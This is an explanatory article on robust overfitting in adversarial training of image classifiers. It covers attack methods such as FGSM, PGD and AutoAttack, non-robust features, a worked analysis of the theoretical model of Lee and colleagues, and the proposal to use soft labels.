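# Soft labels against overfitting to non-robust features in adversarial training

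## What are adversarial training, non-robust features and soft labels?

Adversarial training makes image classifiers harder to fool. Instead of learning from ordinary labelled photographs, the model learns from photographs that an algorithm has altered slightly so that the current version of the model gets them wrong. Past a certain point in training, however, the model often keeps improving against attacks on its training images while getting worse against attacks on new ones. One explanation is that it fits non-robust features, which are patterns in the pixels that predict the label but that a tiny change to the image can reverse. One proposed remedy is to train on soft labels, which spread probability over several classes instead of naming only one.

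### Adversarial examples

A neural network classifier takes an image as a list of pixel values $x$ and computes one score, called a logit, for each of $K$ classes. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ into probabilities,

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}},$$

and the classifier picks the class with the highest one. An adversarial example is an input changed by a small perturbation chosen to make that pick wrong. The best-known case comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, who added a faint pattern to a photograph given to GoogLeNet, a leading classifier of the time. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces the picture: the network's answer changes from "panda" to "gibbon", and a human viewer notices nothing.

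Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the usual definition of "small". If the classifier correctly assigns $x$ to class $c$, an adversarial example is any valid image $x'$ that the classifier assigns to another class and whose distance from $x$ is at most $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget. In most of this literature the distance is $L_\infty$, the largest change to any single pixel value, so every value may change by up to $\varepsilon$. The standard budget for small colour images is 8/255, which lets each red, green or blue value shift by up to 8 levels on a scale from 0 to 255. Some experiments instead use $L_2$, the Euclidean length of the whole change.

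Changes this faint can matter because they add up. Take a linear score $w\cdot x$ over $n$ pixel values, with weights of average size $m$. If an attacker shifts every value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its weight, the score moves by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$. An image from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes on which most of the relevant experiments run, has 3,072 values. At a budget of 8/255 the score can therefore move by about 96 times the average weight. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same trick to work on them, and turned it into an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It takes a single step of full size in the direction that raises the loss $L$, the quantity that training tries to make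 small:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $y$ for the true label.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the one large step with several small ones. It usually starts from a random point within the budget, and each step has the form

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big).$$

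The attack computes how the loss changes with each pixel value at the current point $x^t$ and moves every value by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then clips any value that is more than $\varepsilon$ from the original image or outside the valid range. With $\alpha = 2/255$ and $\varepsilon = 8/255$, a pixel value that starts at its original level and keeps moving in the same direction reaches the $\varepsilon$ limit after four steps. The remaining steps let the attack change the direction in which it moves each value as the gradient changes.

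### Training against an attack

Adversarial training puts such an attack inside the training loop. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work follows:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that most increases the current model's loss on a given image. The outer minimisation looks for weights that keep the loss low under that perturbation. In practice, the trainer alternates between the two. For each small batch of images, it runs a few steps of PGD against the current model, then updates the weights on the perturbed images with their original labels. It has to rerun the attack each time because perturbations that fooled the model with earlier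 weights may not fool it with the current ones.

Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried a version that needed less computation, with FGSM as the attack and a loss that weighted clean and perturbed images equally. On handwritten digits, it cut the error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues added evidence that PGD solves the inner problem reasonably well. They started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that a model robust to PGD would resist any attack that relies on gradients alone, but acknowledged that isolated perturbations with much higher loss might exist. Their best CIFAR-10 model kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tested.

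TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), adds a penalty to the ordinary loss on clean images to push the decision boundary away from the data. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes this penalty as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions on the clean and perturbed versions of an image, which measures how far apart the two probability distributions are.

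### Measuring robustness

Adversarially trained models are evaluated on clean accuracy, the share of unperturbed test images they classify correctly, and robust accuracy, the share they still classify correctly under a particular attack. Robust accuracy is hard to interpret unless the attack is named, because a better attack could find errors that this one missed. Any measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true one.

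Experiments on soft labels repeatedly use three stronger attacks. The CW attack, introduced by Carlini and Wagner (2016) in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, works on the difference between logits rather than on probabilities. Many evaluations run PGD on its loss, $\max_{i\ne y} z_i - z_y$, which is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein, combines two versions of PGD that adjust their step sizes automatically with FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Adaptive auto attack (A3), introduced by Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, uses its early successes against a model to choose where to start later attempts, and stops attacking images that are hard to attack successfully.

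Measured robust accuracy depends considerably on the attack used. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but one or two cases; for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. They attributed failures of plain PGD to its fixed step size and its loss, and some of the inflated figures to gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist but the model's gradients don't lead the attack to them. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still describes it as a popular benchmark. Liu and colleagues later reported even lower robust accuracy on nearly 50 defended models, using about a tenth of the iterations.

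### Robust and non-robust features

Why do small perturbations work on models that classify ordinary photographs so well? Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the models rely on patterns that really do predict the label but that a small perturbation can overturn. They define a feature as any function $f$ from images to real numbers, scaled to have mean zero and variance one over the data. For two classes with labels $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho>0$, if it correlates with the label:

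$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[y\cdot f(x)\big]\ge\rho.$$

It is robust (in full, $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma>0$) if the correlation survives the worst perturbation within the allowed set $\Delta(x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma.$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition for some $\rho$ clearly above zero but fails the second for every $\gamma\ge 0$, so its average correlation with the label becomes negative under attack.

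Suppose a classifier has to tell photographs of cats ($+1$) from photographs of dogs ($-1$). Ear shape is a robust feature, because changing each pixel value by up to 8 levels can't turn a pointed ear into a floppy one. Suppose the cat photographs also contain a faint chequered texture that alternately raises and lowers pixel values by 3 levels, and the dog photographs contain the same texture with the signs reversed. People wouldn't see the texture, but it would identify the animal perfectly. An attacker who can change each pixel value by up to 8 levels can turn each $+3$ into $-5$ and each $-3$ into $+5$. The cat photograph then contains the dog texture at a strength of 5 levels, compared with 3 in real dog photographs.

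*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) gives the formula behind this arithmetic. For a linear feature with weights $a$, the correlation under attack equals the ordinary correlation minus a penalty. With an $L_\infty$ budget of $\varepsilon$, the penalty is $\varepsilon\|a\|_1/\sigma$, where $\|a\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $a\cdot x$ over the data. If nothing else in the images affects the texture score, its ordinary correlation is 1, the penalty is $8/3$, and the correlation under attack is $-5/3$. The penalty is largest for features whose values vary little across images relative to the size of their weights.

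Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real data contain non-robust features. They perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image slightly until a standard model assigned it to a target class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, because an image that still clearly shows a dog may now be labelled "cat". A new network trained on these images still reached 63.3% accuracy on the original, correctly labelled test set when the target classes were random, and 43.7% when each source class had a fixed target. Guessing would give 10%, and ordinary training gave 95.3%.

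Goh showed in a comment, *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), that faint robust cues in the perturbations could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the random version. The fixed-target result is harder to explain this way, because the visible, robust features consistently point to the wrong class and should lower test accuracy. Still, not every adversarial example is a feature. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed some that do not transfer between models and contain nothing useful for training a new one. Ilyas and colleagues accept that vulnerability can have other causes.

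The formal definition is also looser than the idea behind it. Goh pointed out that a mixture of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one can count as useful and non-robust. Ilyas and colleagues agreed, but replied that such features could not have produced their fixed-target result. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) note in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* that real features show no clear line between robust and non-robust, so in practice someone has to choose a threshold for $\gamma$.

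Adversarial training can overfit to non-robust features, even though the inner attack exploits them and minimising the worst-case loss should therefore steer the model away from them. Features are defined as robust or non-robust by averages over the whole data distribution, but training uses only a finite sample, in which a non-robust feature may look robust. Lee, Lee and Yoon (2020) named this failure adversarial feature overfitting in *Adversarial Vertex Mixup*.

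### Robust overfitting

Deep learning practitioners usually trained for as long as they could, because longer training rarely lowers test accuracy on ordinary images. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed that this practice leads to serious overfitting in adversarial training. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues with a budget of 8/255 and a 10-step PGD attack, and cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, after 100 and again after 150 passes through the training data. Robust accuracy on the test set under PGD peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then declined to 48.6% by the end of training, while the loss on perturbed training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting and found it on every data set they tried.

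| Data set | Budget ($L_\infty$) | Best robust accuracy (PGD) | Robust accuracy at the end (PGD) | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet (large photographs) | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |

These accuracies are 100% minus the error rates that Rice and colleagues report. The final ImageNet figure varied by about 9 points either way over the last passes. Smoother learning-rate schedules did not remove the effect. Larger networks reached higher robust accuracy but still lost a good part of it by the end. With TRADES, robust accuracy fell from 55.9% at its best to 49.4%.

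The remedy that takes the least compute is early stopping, which means keeping the model from the point in training when its robust accuracy on held-out images was highest. With 1,000 training images set aside for this purpose, a mid-sized network (a ResNet-18) had 53.1% robust accuracy under PGD, against 53.3% for the best checkpoint chosen in hindsight. Early stopping also raised doubts about several years of apparent progress. Plain PGD training, stopped at its best checkpoint, reached 57.7% under a 20-step PGD attack, slightly above the 56.6% that the TRADES paper had reported with the same architecture and number of attack steps. None of the other common remedies that Rice and colleagues tried, such as penalties on large weights or masking out parts of the image, did better than early stopping when used alone and trained to the end. A new remedy should therefore prevent the decline in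 robust accuracy, and its best model should also beat the best model that early stopping would have saved.

### Soft labels

The usual label for a training image is one-hot: it puts probability 1 on the true class and 0 on all the others. A soft label $q$ spreads the probability over several classes, and the usual loss, cross-entropy, accommodates it without any change:

$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k \ln p_k .$$

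With a one-hot label only the true class contributes, and the loss reduces to $-\ln p_y$.

Label smoothing is the simplest soft label. In the form that Lee and colleagues use, the true class receives a fixed weight $\lambda$ and the other classes share the remainder equally:

$$q_k=\begin{cases}\lambda & \text{if } k \text{ is the true class,}\\[2pt] \dfrac{1-\lambda}{K-1} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

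For ten classes and $\lambda=0.9$, the true class gets 0.9 and each of the nine others about 0.011.

Papers use two opposite conventions for the smoothing parameter, which matters when comparing their settings. Lee and colleagues give the weight that the true class keeps. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015), which introduced the technique, gives the weight removed and writes it as $\varepsilon$, which is also the usual symbol for the perturbation budget. With ten classes, a setting of 0.1 is mild smoothing under the second convention, but under the first it gives every class equal weight, which erases the label. The original method also spreads the removed weight over all $K$ classes, including the true one. The true class's final weight, denoted $\lambda$ throughout, is therefore $1-(K-1)\beta/K$, where $\beta$ is the share removed; this formula is printed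 in *Deep Visual Re-Identification with Confidence* (2019). For ten classes and $\beta=0.1$, $\lambda=0.91$.

Smoothing changes what the model is aiming at. Cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the label, $p_k=q_k$ for every class. Under softmax the ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, $p_y/p_k=e^{z_y-z_k}$. If we set that ratio equal to the ratio in the smoothed label and take logarithms, we get the gap between the true class's logit and each of the others at the optimum:

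$$z_y - z_k = \ln\frac{\lambda(K-1)}{1-\lambda}.$$

For ten classes, this is $\ln 81\approx 4.39$ at $\lambda=0.9$ and $\ln 36\approx 3.58$ at $\lambda=0.8$. A one-hot label has no finite optimum, since the expression grows without limit as $\lambda$ approaches 1.

The difference is easy to see if we write the loss as a function of the gap $g$, with all the wrong classes level:

$$L(g)=\ln\!\big(1+(K-1)e^{-g}\big)+(1-\lambda)\,g .$$

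The first term always falls as $g$ grows. For a one-hot label it is the whole loss, so training can keep lowering the loss by widening the gap, even on an image that the model already classifies with near certainty. Smoothing adds the second term, which increases with the gap. At $\lambda=0.9$ and $K=10$, the loss is about 0.54 at the optimal gap of 4.39 and about 1.00 at a gap of 10, whereas the one-hot loss at a gap of 10 is only 0.0004. Adversarial training applies the same target to the perturbed image, so raising confidence beyond the optimal gap no longer lowers the loss on perturbed images that the model already classifies correctly.

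Mixup and distillation also produce soft labels. Mixup blends two training images and their labels in the same proportion. An image that is 70% cat and 30% dog gets a label with 0.7 on "cat" and 0.3 on "dog". Distillation, in the version Carlini and Wagner describe, trains one network normally, then uses its output probabilities on the training images as labels for a second network.

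## How could adversarial training overfit to non-robust features?

Lee and colleagues explain adversarial feature overfitting with a small mathematical model that combines two earlier results. One is that learning a robust classifier can take far more training examples than learning an accurate one. The other is that adversarial training gives no weight to features that an attacker can reverse. In their model, too little data makes some weak features look robust, and adversarial training then appears to push the weights on the remaining weak features below their best value. Checking the model by hand confirms that the weak features that look robust do harm, but does not confirm that the low weights on the others do.

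### Robust learning takes more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied the need for data in a simple setting. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input consists of $d$ values that follow

$$x\sim\mathcal{N}(y\,\theta^{\star},\,\sigma^2 I).$$

Each value equals the label times a fixed number $\theta^\star_i$, plus independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The typical $\theta^\star_i$ has size 1, while $\sigma$ may be much larger, up to a constant times $d^{1/4}$.

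A single labelled example is enough to classify clean inputs well. A classifier that uses $yx$, the example multiplied by its label, as its weights has an error of at most 1% with high probability. Most of these weights are poor estimates of $\theta^\star_i$, but their errors largely cancel when the classifier adds up $d$ values. An attacker prevents the cancellation by moving every value in the direction that favours the wrong label. Against an $L_\infty$ attack with a moderate budget $\varepsilon$, the same method needs weights averaged over roughly $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples. No learning algorithm can do much better, because with fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, the expected robust error of any classifier it learns is close to one half.

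The proof shows why the extra examples are needed. After $n$ examples, the best estimate of each $\theta^\star_i$ is shrunk toward zero, with a typical size of $\sqrt{n/(\sigma^2+n)}$. As long as all these estimates are smaller than the attack budget $\varepsilon$, an attacker can subtract the whole estimated difference between the classes from a new input, which leaves the classifier no information about the class. More examples raise the estimates above $\varepsilon$.

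Real images show a similar gap. On CIFAR-10, Schmidt and colleagues trained a network that fitted its training images almost perfectly under PGD but had only 47% robust accuracy on test images. Its clean accuracy was about 87%. The amount of extra data needed for robustness depends on the kind of data. If every input value is either $+1$ or $-1$, rounding each value to the nearer of the two undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, so one example is again enough. A similar thresholding layer helped on MNIST, whose handwritten digits are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

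*On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2023) lists results of this kind as one explanation of the gap between robust accuracy in training and on new data. A shortage of data alone does not explain why robust overfitting begins partway through training, so Lee and colleagues had to explain how adversarial training changes the weights.

### Adversarial training drops weak features

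The idea comes from a model in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). In this model, one feature equals the label $y$ with probability $p$, say 95%, and its opposite otherwise. Another $d$ features follow $\mathcal N(\eta y,1)$ with a small $\eta$, so each predicts the label only weakly, but their average can predict it well. With 10,000 weak features and $\eta=0.03$, the average has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 0.01, and its sign matches the label more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.06 can move the mean to $-0.03y$, which makes the sign wrong more than 99% of the time.

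Adversarial training avoids this problem by giving the weak features zero weight. The worst $L_\infty$ attack of size $\varepsilon$ on a linear classifier with weights $w$ lowers the score for the true class by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, so a weak feature with positive weight $w_i$ contributes $w_i(\eta-\varepsilon)$ to that score on average. If $\eta<\varepsilon$, this contribution is negative, and setting the weight to zero lowers the loss. Tsipras and colleagues proved that for $\varepsilon\ge 2\eta$ the trained classifier uses only the first feature, so its clean and robust accuracy are both $p$.

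Their rule of thumb is that a feature helps against an attack only if its average correlation with the label is at least $\varepsilon$. As this predicts, a linear classifier they adversarially trained to tell handwritten fives from sevens gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reported that adversarial training dropped exactly the non-robust features from its toy models.

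The proof concerns the expected loss over the whole data distribution. Lee and colleagues restate the result for the empirical risk, the average loss over a finite training sample. The result can fail for the empirical risk because a weak feature may look strong in the sample by chance, and their own model depends on this possibility.

### The model of Lee and colleagues

In the true distribution, the label is again $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the features follow

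$$x_1\sim\mathcal N(y,\sigma_A^2),\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,\sigma_B^2),$$

with $0\le\eta<1$ and $\sigma_A$ much smaller than $\sigma_B$. The first feature is robust, because it stays close to the label and a small perturbation cannot change its sign. The other $d$ features are weak.

The training sample looks different. Lee and colleagues assume that, for lack of data, $c$ of the weak features have a misleading distribution in the sample. For simplicity, they give these the distribution of the robust feature:

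$$x_1,\dots,x_{c+1}\sim\mathcal N(y,\sigma_A^2),\qquad x_{c+2},\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,\sigma_B^2).$$

The $c$ look-alike features are indistinguishable from $x_1$ during training, but on new data they are as weak as the $d-c$ ordinary weak features. The classifier predicts the sign of $w\cdot x$, with non-negative weights that add up to 1.

Theorem 1 is about noise. It returns to the data of Schmidt and colleagues and compares a classifier that faces no attack, on data with noise $\sigma_s$, with one that faces an attack on data with less noise, $\sigma_r=\nu\sigma_s$. With high probability, the two have the same guaranteed error if

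$$\varepsilon\le\frac{(2\sqrt n-1)(1-\nu)}{2\sqrt n+4\sigma_s}.$$

For $n=100$ and $\sigma_s=1$, halving the noise allows a budget of about 0.40. With equal noise ($\nu=1$) the allowed budget is zero. The theorem compares upper bounds on the error rather than the errors themselves, but it is plausible that a classifier under attack needs less noise to do equally well. From here on, Lee and colleagues judge a classifier by the variance of its output $w\cdot x$.

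Theorems 2 and 3 look for the weights that minimise this variance. The classifier gives $x_1$ and the look-alikes the same weight $w_A$, since it cannot tell them apart, and each ordinary weak feature gets $w_B$. In the training sample, the variance is lowest at

$$w_B=\frac{\sigma_A^2}{(d-c)\sigma_A^2+(c+1)\sigma_B^2}\approx 0.$$

This is Theorem 2. On the sample, $c+1$ features appear almost free of noise, so there is little reason to use any others. Under the true distribution, the look-alikes are as noisy as the other weak features, and the variance becomes

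$$\sigma_A^2 w_A^2+\sigma_B^2\big(c\,w_A^2+(d-c)\,w_B^2\big).$$

Spreading weight over more independent noisy features now averages out some of the noise. Theorem 3 gives the minimum, with $\sigma_A$ neglected:

$$w_B\approx\frac{c}{cd+2c+1}.$$

Lee and colleagues formally define adversarial feature overfitting as the mismatch between the value of $w_B$ that minimises the variance on new data and the value that training produces. The variance-minimising value is above zero, but adversarial training drives $w_B$ to zero. They propose soft labels as a way to stop $w_B$ from reaching zero.

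### A worked example

Suppose there are ten weak features, three of them look-alikes, so that $d=10$, $c=3$ and seven ordinary weak features remain. Let $\sigma_B=1$ and treat $\sigma_A$ as zero. Theorem 3 then puts a weight of $3/37\approx0.081$ on each of the seven. The robust feature and the three look-alikes get $4/37\approx0.108$ each, and the variance of the output on new data is

$$3\left(\tfrac{4}{37}\right)^2+7\left(\tfrac{3}{37}\right)^2=\tfrac{3}{37}\approx0.081.$$

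Once adversarial training has driven $w_B$ to zero, the robust feature and the look-alikes each have a weight of $1/4$. The variance is then $3\times(1/4)^2=0.1875$, more than twice as high.

If a training run starts with equal weights of $1/11\approx0.091$ on all eleven features and gradually lowers $w_B$ to zero, the variance first falls slightly, from 0.083 to 0.081, and then climbs to 0.1875. If lower variance always meant higher robust accuracy, robust accuracy on new data would rise and then fall, much as it did in the experiments of Rice and colleagues.

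### Variance is only half of robust accuracy

The weak step is from Theorem 1 to Theorem 3. Theorem 1 lowers the noise without moving the class means, but Theorem 3 changes the weights, which also moves the mean of the output. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) gives an extreme example of why the mean matters. It compares two problems that have unit noise and are equally hard without an attack. In one, all $d$ features have a mean of $6/\sqrt d$ times the label. In the other, a single feature has a mean of 6 times the label and the rest carry no information. Against an attack with a budget of $6/\sqrt d$, no classifier can beat chance on the first problem, while the second remains almost perfectly solvable when $d$ is large.

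In the model of Lee and colleagues, the weights add up to 1, so the worst attack always subtracts exactly $\varepsilon$ from $y\,w\cdot x$. If $m$ is the mean of $y\,w\cdot x$ on new data and $s$ its standard deviation, then

$$\text{robust accuracy}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{m-\varepsilon}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The numerator is the mean margin under attack. Reducing the noise raises robust accuracy only if the margin does not shrink even faster.

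With $\eta=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.2$, the attacker in the worked example can reverse the weak features. When $w_B=0$, the robust feature contributes 0.25 to the mean and the three look-alikes contribute 0.025 each, for a total of 0.325. The attack subtracts 0.2, leaving a margin of 0.125. The table compares this classifier with the one from Theorem 3 and with one that uses only the robust feature. The accuracies are calculated from the model, not reported by Lee and colleagues.

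| | Zero weight on the ordinary weak features | Weights from Theorem 3 | All weight on $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on $x_1$ | 0.25 | 0.108 | 1 |
| Weight on each look-alike | 0.25 | 0.108 | 0 |
| Weight on each ordinary weak feature | 0 | 0.081 | 0 |
| Variance of the output | 0.1875 | 0.081 | about 0 |
| Mean margin without an attack | 0.325 | 0.197 | 1 |
| Mean margin under the worst attack | 0.125 | −0.003 | 0.8 |
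| Clean accuracy | 77% | 76% | about 100% |
| Robust accuracy (worst $L_\infty$ attack) | 61% | 50% | about 100% |

The weights from Theorem 3 make the output less noisy, but they also eliminate the margin, because they put more than half of the total weight on ordinary weak features, which the attack turns against the classifier. In the imagined training run from equal weights, robust accuracy on new data rises throughout, from 47% at the start to 50% at the supposed optimum and 61% at the end, so adversarial training does not overshoot an optimum here.

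These numbers are not a special case. Let $t$ be the total weight on the ordinary weak features, and let $m_0$ and $s_0$ be the margin under attack and the standard deviation when $t=0$. The margin and the standard deviation at any other $t$ are

$$m_t=(1-t)\,m_0+t(\eta-\varepsilon),\qquad s_t=\sqrt{(1-t)^2s_0^2+\frac{t^2\sigma_B^2}{d-c}}.$$

If $\eta<\varepsilon$, the second term of the margin is negative, so the margin is below $(1-t)m_0$ for any $t$ between 0 and 1. The standard deviation is at least $(1-t)s_0$, because the ordinary weak features add their own noise. If $m_0$ is positive, the ratio $m_t/s_t$ is therefore lower than $m_0/s_0$, and robust accuracy is highest at zero weight ($t=0$). If $m_0$ is negative, the margin is negative for every $t$, and robust accuracy stays below 50% however the weight is divided.

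With a larger $\eta$, the argument would apply to weak robust features instead of non-robust ones. Giving the ordinary weak features a small weight instead of zero raises robust accuracy exactly when $\eta>\varepsilon$. In the worked example with $\eta=0.3$ and $\varepsilon=0.2$, robust accuracy is about 74% with zero weight and about 75% with the best division of the weight. The weights from Theorem 3 give 73%, so even here minimising the variance misses the best value. Training on the misleading sample would still drive $w_B$ towards zero, because the look-alikes seem so much better, and this would lose a little robust accuracy. But a feature with $\eta>\varepsilon$ keeps its correlation with the label under attack, which is why it counts as robust. It also lies outside the proof that Lee and colleagues give for the zero weight, which assumes $\eta<\varepsilon$.

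Work on optimal classifiers points the same way. Dan and colleagues give a formula, simplified from an earlier result, for the best robust classifier when two classes have Gaussian distributions that differ only in the sign of their means. For independent features with non-negative means $\mu_i$ and an $L_\infty$ attack, the formula reduces to

$$w_i=\frac{\max(\mu_i-\varepsilon,\,0)}{\sigma_i^2}.$$

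Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, call this soft-thresholding of the mean and note that it leaves non-robust features unused, in agreement with Tsipras and colleagues. In the worked example, the formula puts all the weight on $x_1$ and none on the ordinary weak features or the look-alikes. Adversarial training also gives the ordinary weak features zero weight, but it wrongly gives weight to the look-alikes.

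### Look-alike features do the damage

The trained classifier has a robust accuracy of only 61% on new data because three quarters of its weight is on look-alikes. On the training sample it is almost perfect, even under attack, because all four features it uses have a mean of $y$ there and hardly any noise. The gap widens with more look-alikes. With the same $\eta$, $\varepsilon$ and noise, robust accuracy on new data falls from 76% with one look-alike to 61% with three and 53% with six.

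The objection does not affect this part of the explanation. A sampling accident can still make a weak feature look robust, and adversarial training will then rely on it. A later model from the same group, in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), gives ordinary weak features zero weight and similarly attributes the loss of robust accuracy to a "memorization feature" that is robust in training but non-robust at test time.

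Lee and colleagues assume such accidents rather than deriving their likelihood from a sample size. Tsipras and colleagues use coin tosses to illustrate why some features will seem to predict the label through chance alone. In $N$ tosses of a fair coin, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about $\sqrt N$. Similarly, for a feature with unit noise, the average correlation in a sample of $n$ images differs from its true value by about $1/\sqrt n$. With 100 images, a feature whose true correlation is 0.1 has roughly a 16% chance of exceeding a budget of 0.2 and looking worth keeping. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the same accident would need a deviation of more than 22 standard errors. To look like $x_1$, the feature would also have to lose nearly all its noise.

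A fixed feature is therefore very unlikely to become a convincing look-alike by chance alone in a large data set. But a neural network constructs its own features during training, and it can construct ones that match details of individual training images.

Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, proved that adversarial training can overfit to non-robust features in a two-layer network trained on synthetic images. In each image, one patch contains a signal that identifies the class, and the other patches contain random noise. A few training images have a type of signal that the network cannot represent. The network first learns the signal in the remaining images, which then hardly affect the weights. The few difficult images still have a high loss, and the network can lower it only by memorising their noise. An attacker can then use the memorised noise to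 outweigh the true signal in a new image. The robust error on new data tends to zero when the training set has no difficult images, but with them it is at least about one half, even if the new images contain only the signal that the network has learned.

Two assumptions make memorisation easier in this proof than it may be in practice. First, the number of values in each patch must be at least on the order of the square of the number of training images, whereas CIFAR-10 has 3,072 values per image and 50,000 training images. Second, the attack used during training can change only the patch with the signal, so the network never trains against perturbations of the noise it memorises, even though the attack on new images can change every patch.

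## What evidence is there that real networks memorise non-robust features?

The most detailed evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who trained a mid-sized network (a PreActResNet-18) on CIFAR-10 for up to 1,000 epochs, or passes through the training images, against 10-step PGD with a budget of 8/255. They concluded that robust overfitting begins when a cut in the learning rate lets the network memorise non-robust features. Their experiments leave little doubt that the cut triggers the overfitting and that the network then resists training perturbations that used to fool it, but the evidence that it does so by memorising non-robust features is weaker.

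### Training as a game

Wang and colleagues treat adversarial training as a game in which an attacker and a trainer alternate moves. At a constant learning rate of 0.1, the game reaches a balance, with robust accuracy roughly level on both training and test images. The trainer classifies some perturbed images correctly by using robust features, but cannot fit the non-robust features that the attacker keeps altering.

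The usual schedule divides the learning rate by 10 after epoch 100 and again after epoch 150. When Wang and colleagues moved the cut to other points in training, overfitting began right after it each time, and it never began without a cut. They also tried dividing the rate at epoch 100 by factors from 1 (no cut) to 20, and larger cuts led to more overfitting. These runs differed only in the learning rate, so they show that cutting it causes the overfitting, but they don't show what the network learns after the cut.

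Smaller steps allow finer adjustments, so the trainer can draw a more complicated decision boundary in the small region around each training image. Wang and colleagues also borrow a theoretical result that, in ordinary training, a small learning rate favours patterns that are hard to fit but generalise easily. They identify these patterns with non-robust features. This comparison fits poorly, since what the network memorises after the learning rate cut does not improve its robustness on new images.

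### How memorising could open a shortcut

In the earlier example, the cat and dog photographs have opposite faint textures. During training, the attacker adds dog texture to a photograph of a cat, and the network classifies the result as a dog. After the learning-rate cut, the trainer manages to fit this image with its original label, so the network learns to treat dog texture as a sign of a cat. Before the cut, an attacker had to add cat texture to make the network mistake a new photograph of a dog for a cat. After the cut, adding more dog texture is enough, and the attacker finds this change more easily because the photograph already contains that texture.

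The network cannot have learned this false association for dog texture in general, or it would start to misclassify ordinary dogs. Its clean accuracy instead rises from 81.6% at the best checkpoint to 84.7% at the end of training, while its robust accuracy under AutoAttack falls from 47.5% to 42.3%. The false association must be limited to particular images or combinations of details, so it is more like the image-specific noise in Lee and Chung's proof than the cat-and-dog example suggests.

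### Does the network memorise what the attacker adds?

To test for memorisation, Wang and colleagues saved the network at epoch 60, before any cut in the learning rate, and attacked its training images with 20-step PGD at 16/255. They kept the perturbed images that it misclassified and gave them to later versions of the network, from epoch 150 on. Without a cut, the later versions classified fewer than 25% of these images correctly. With a cut, the later versions classified most of them correctly, but robustness on test images did not improve.

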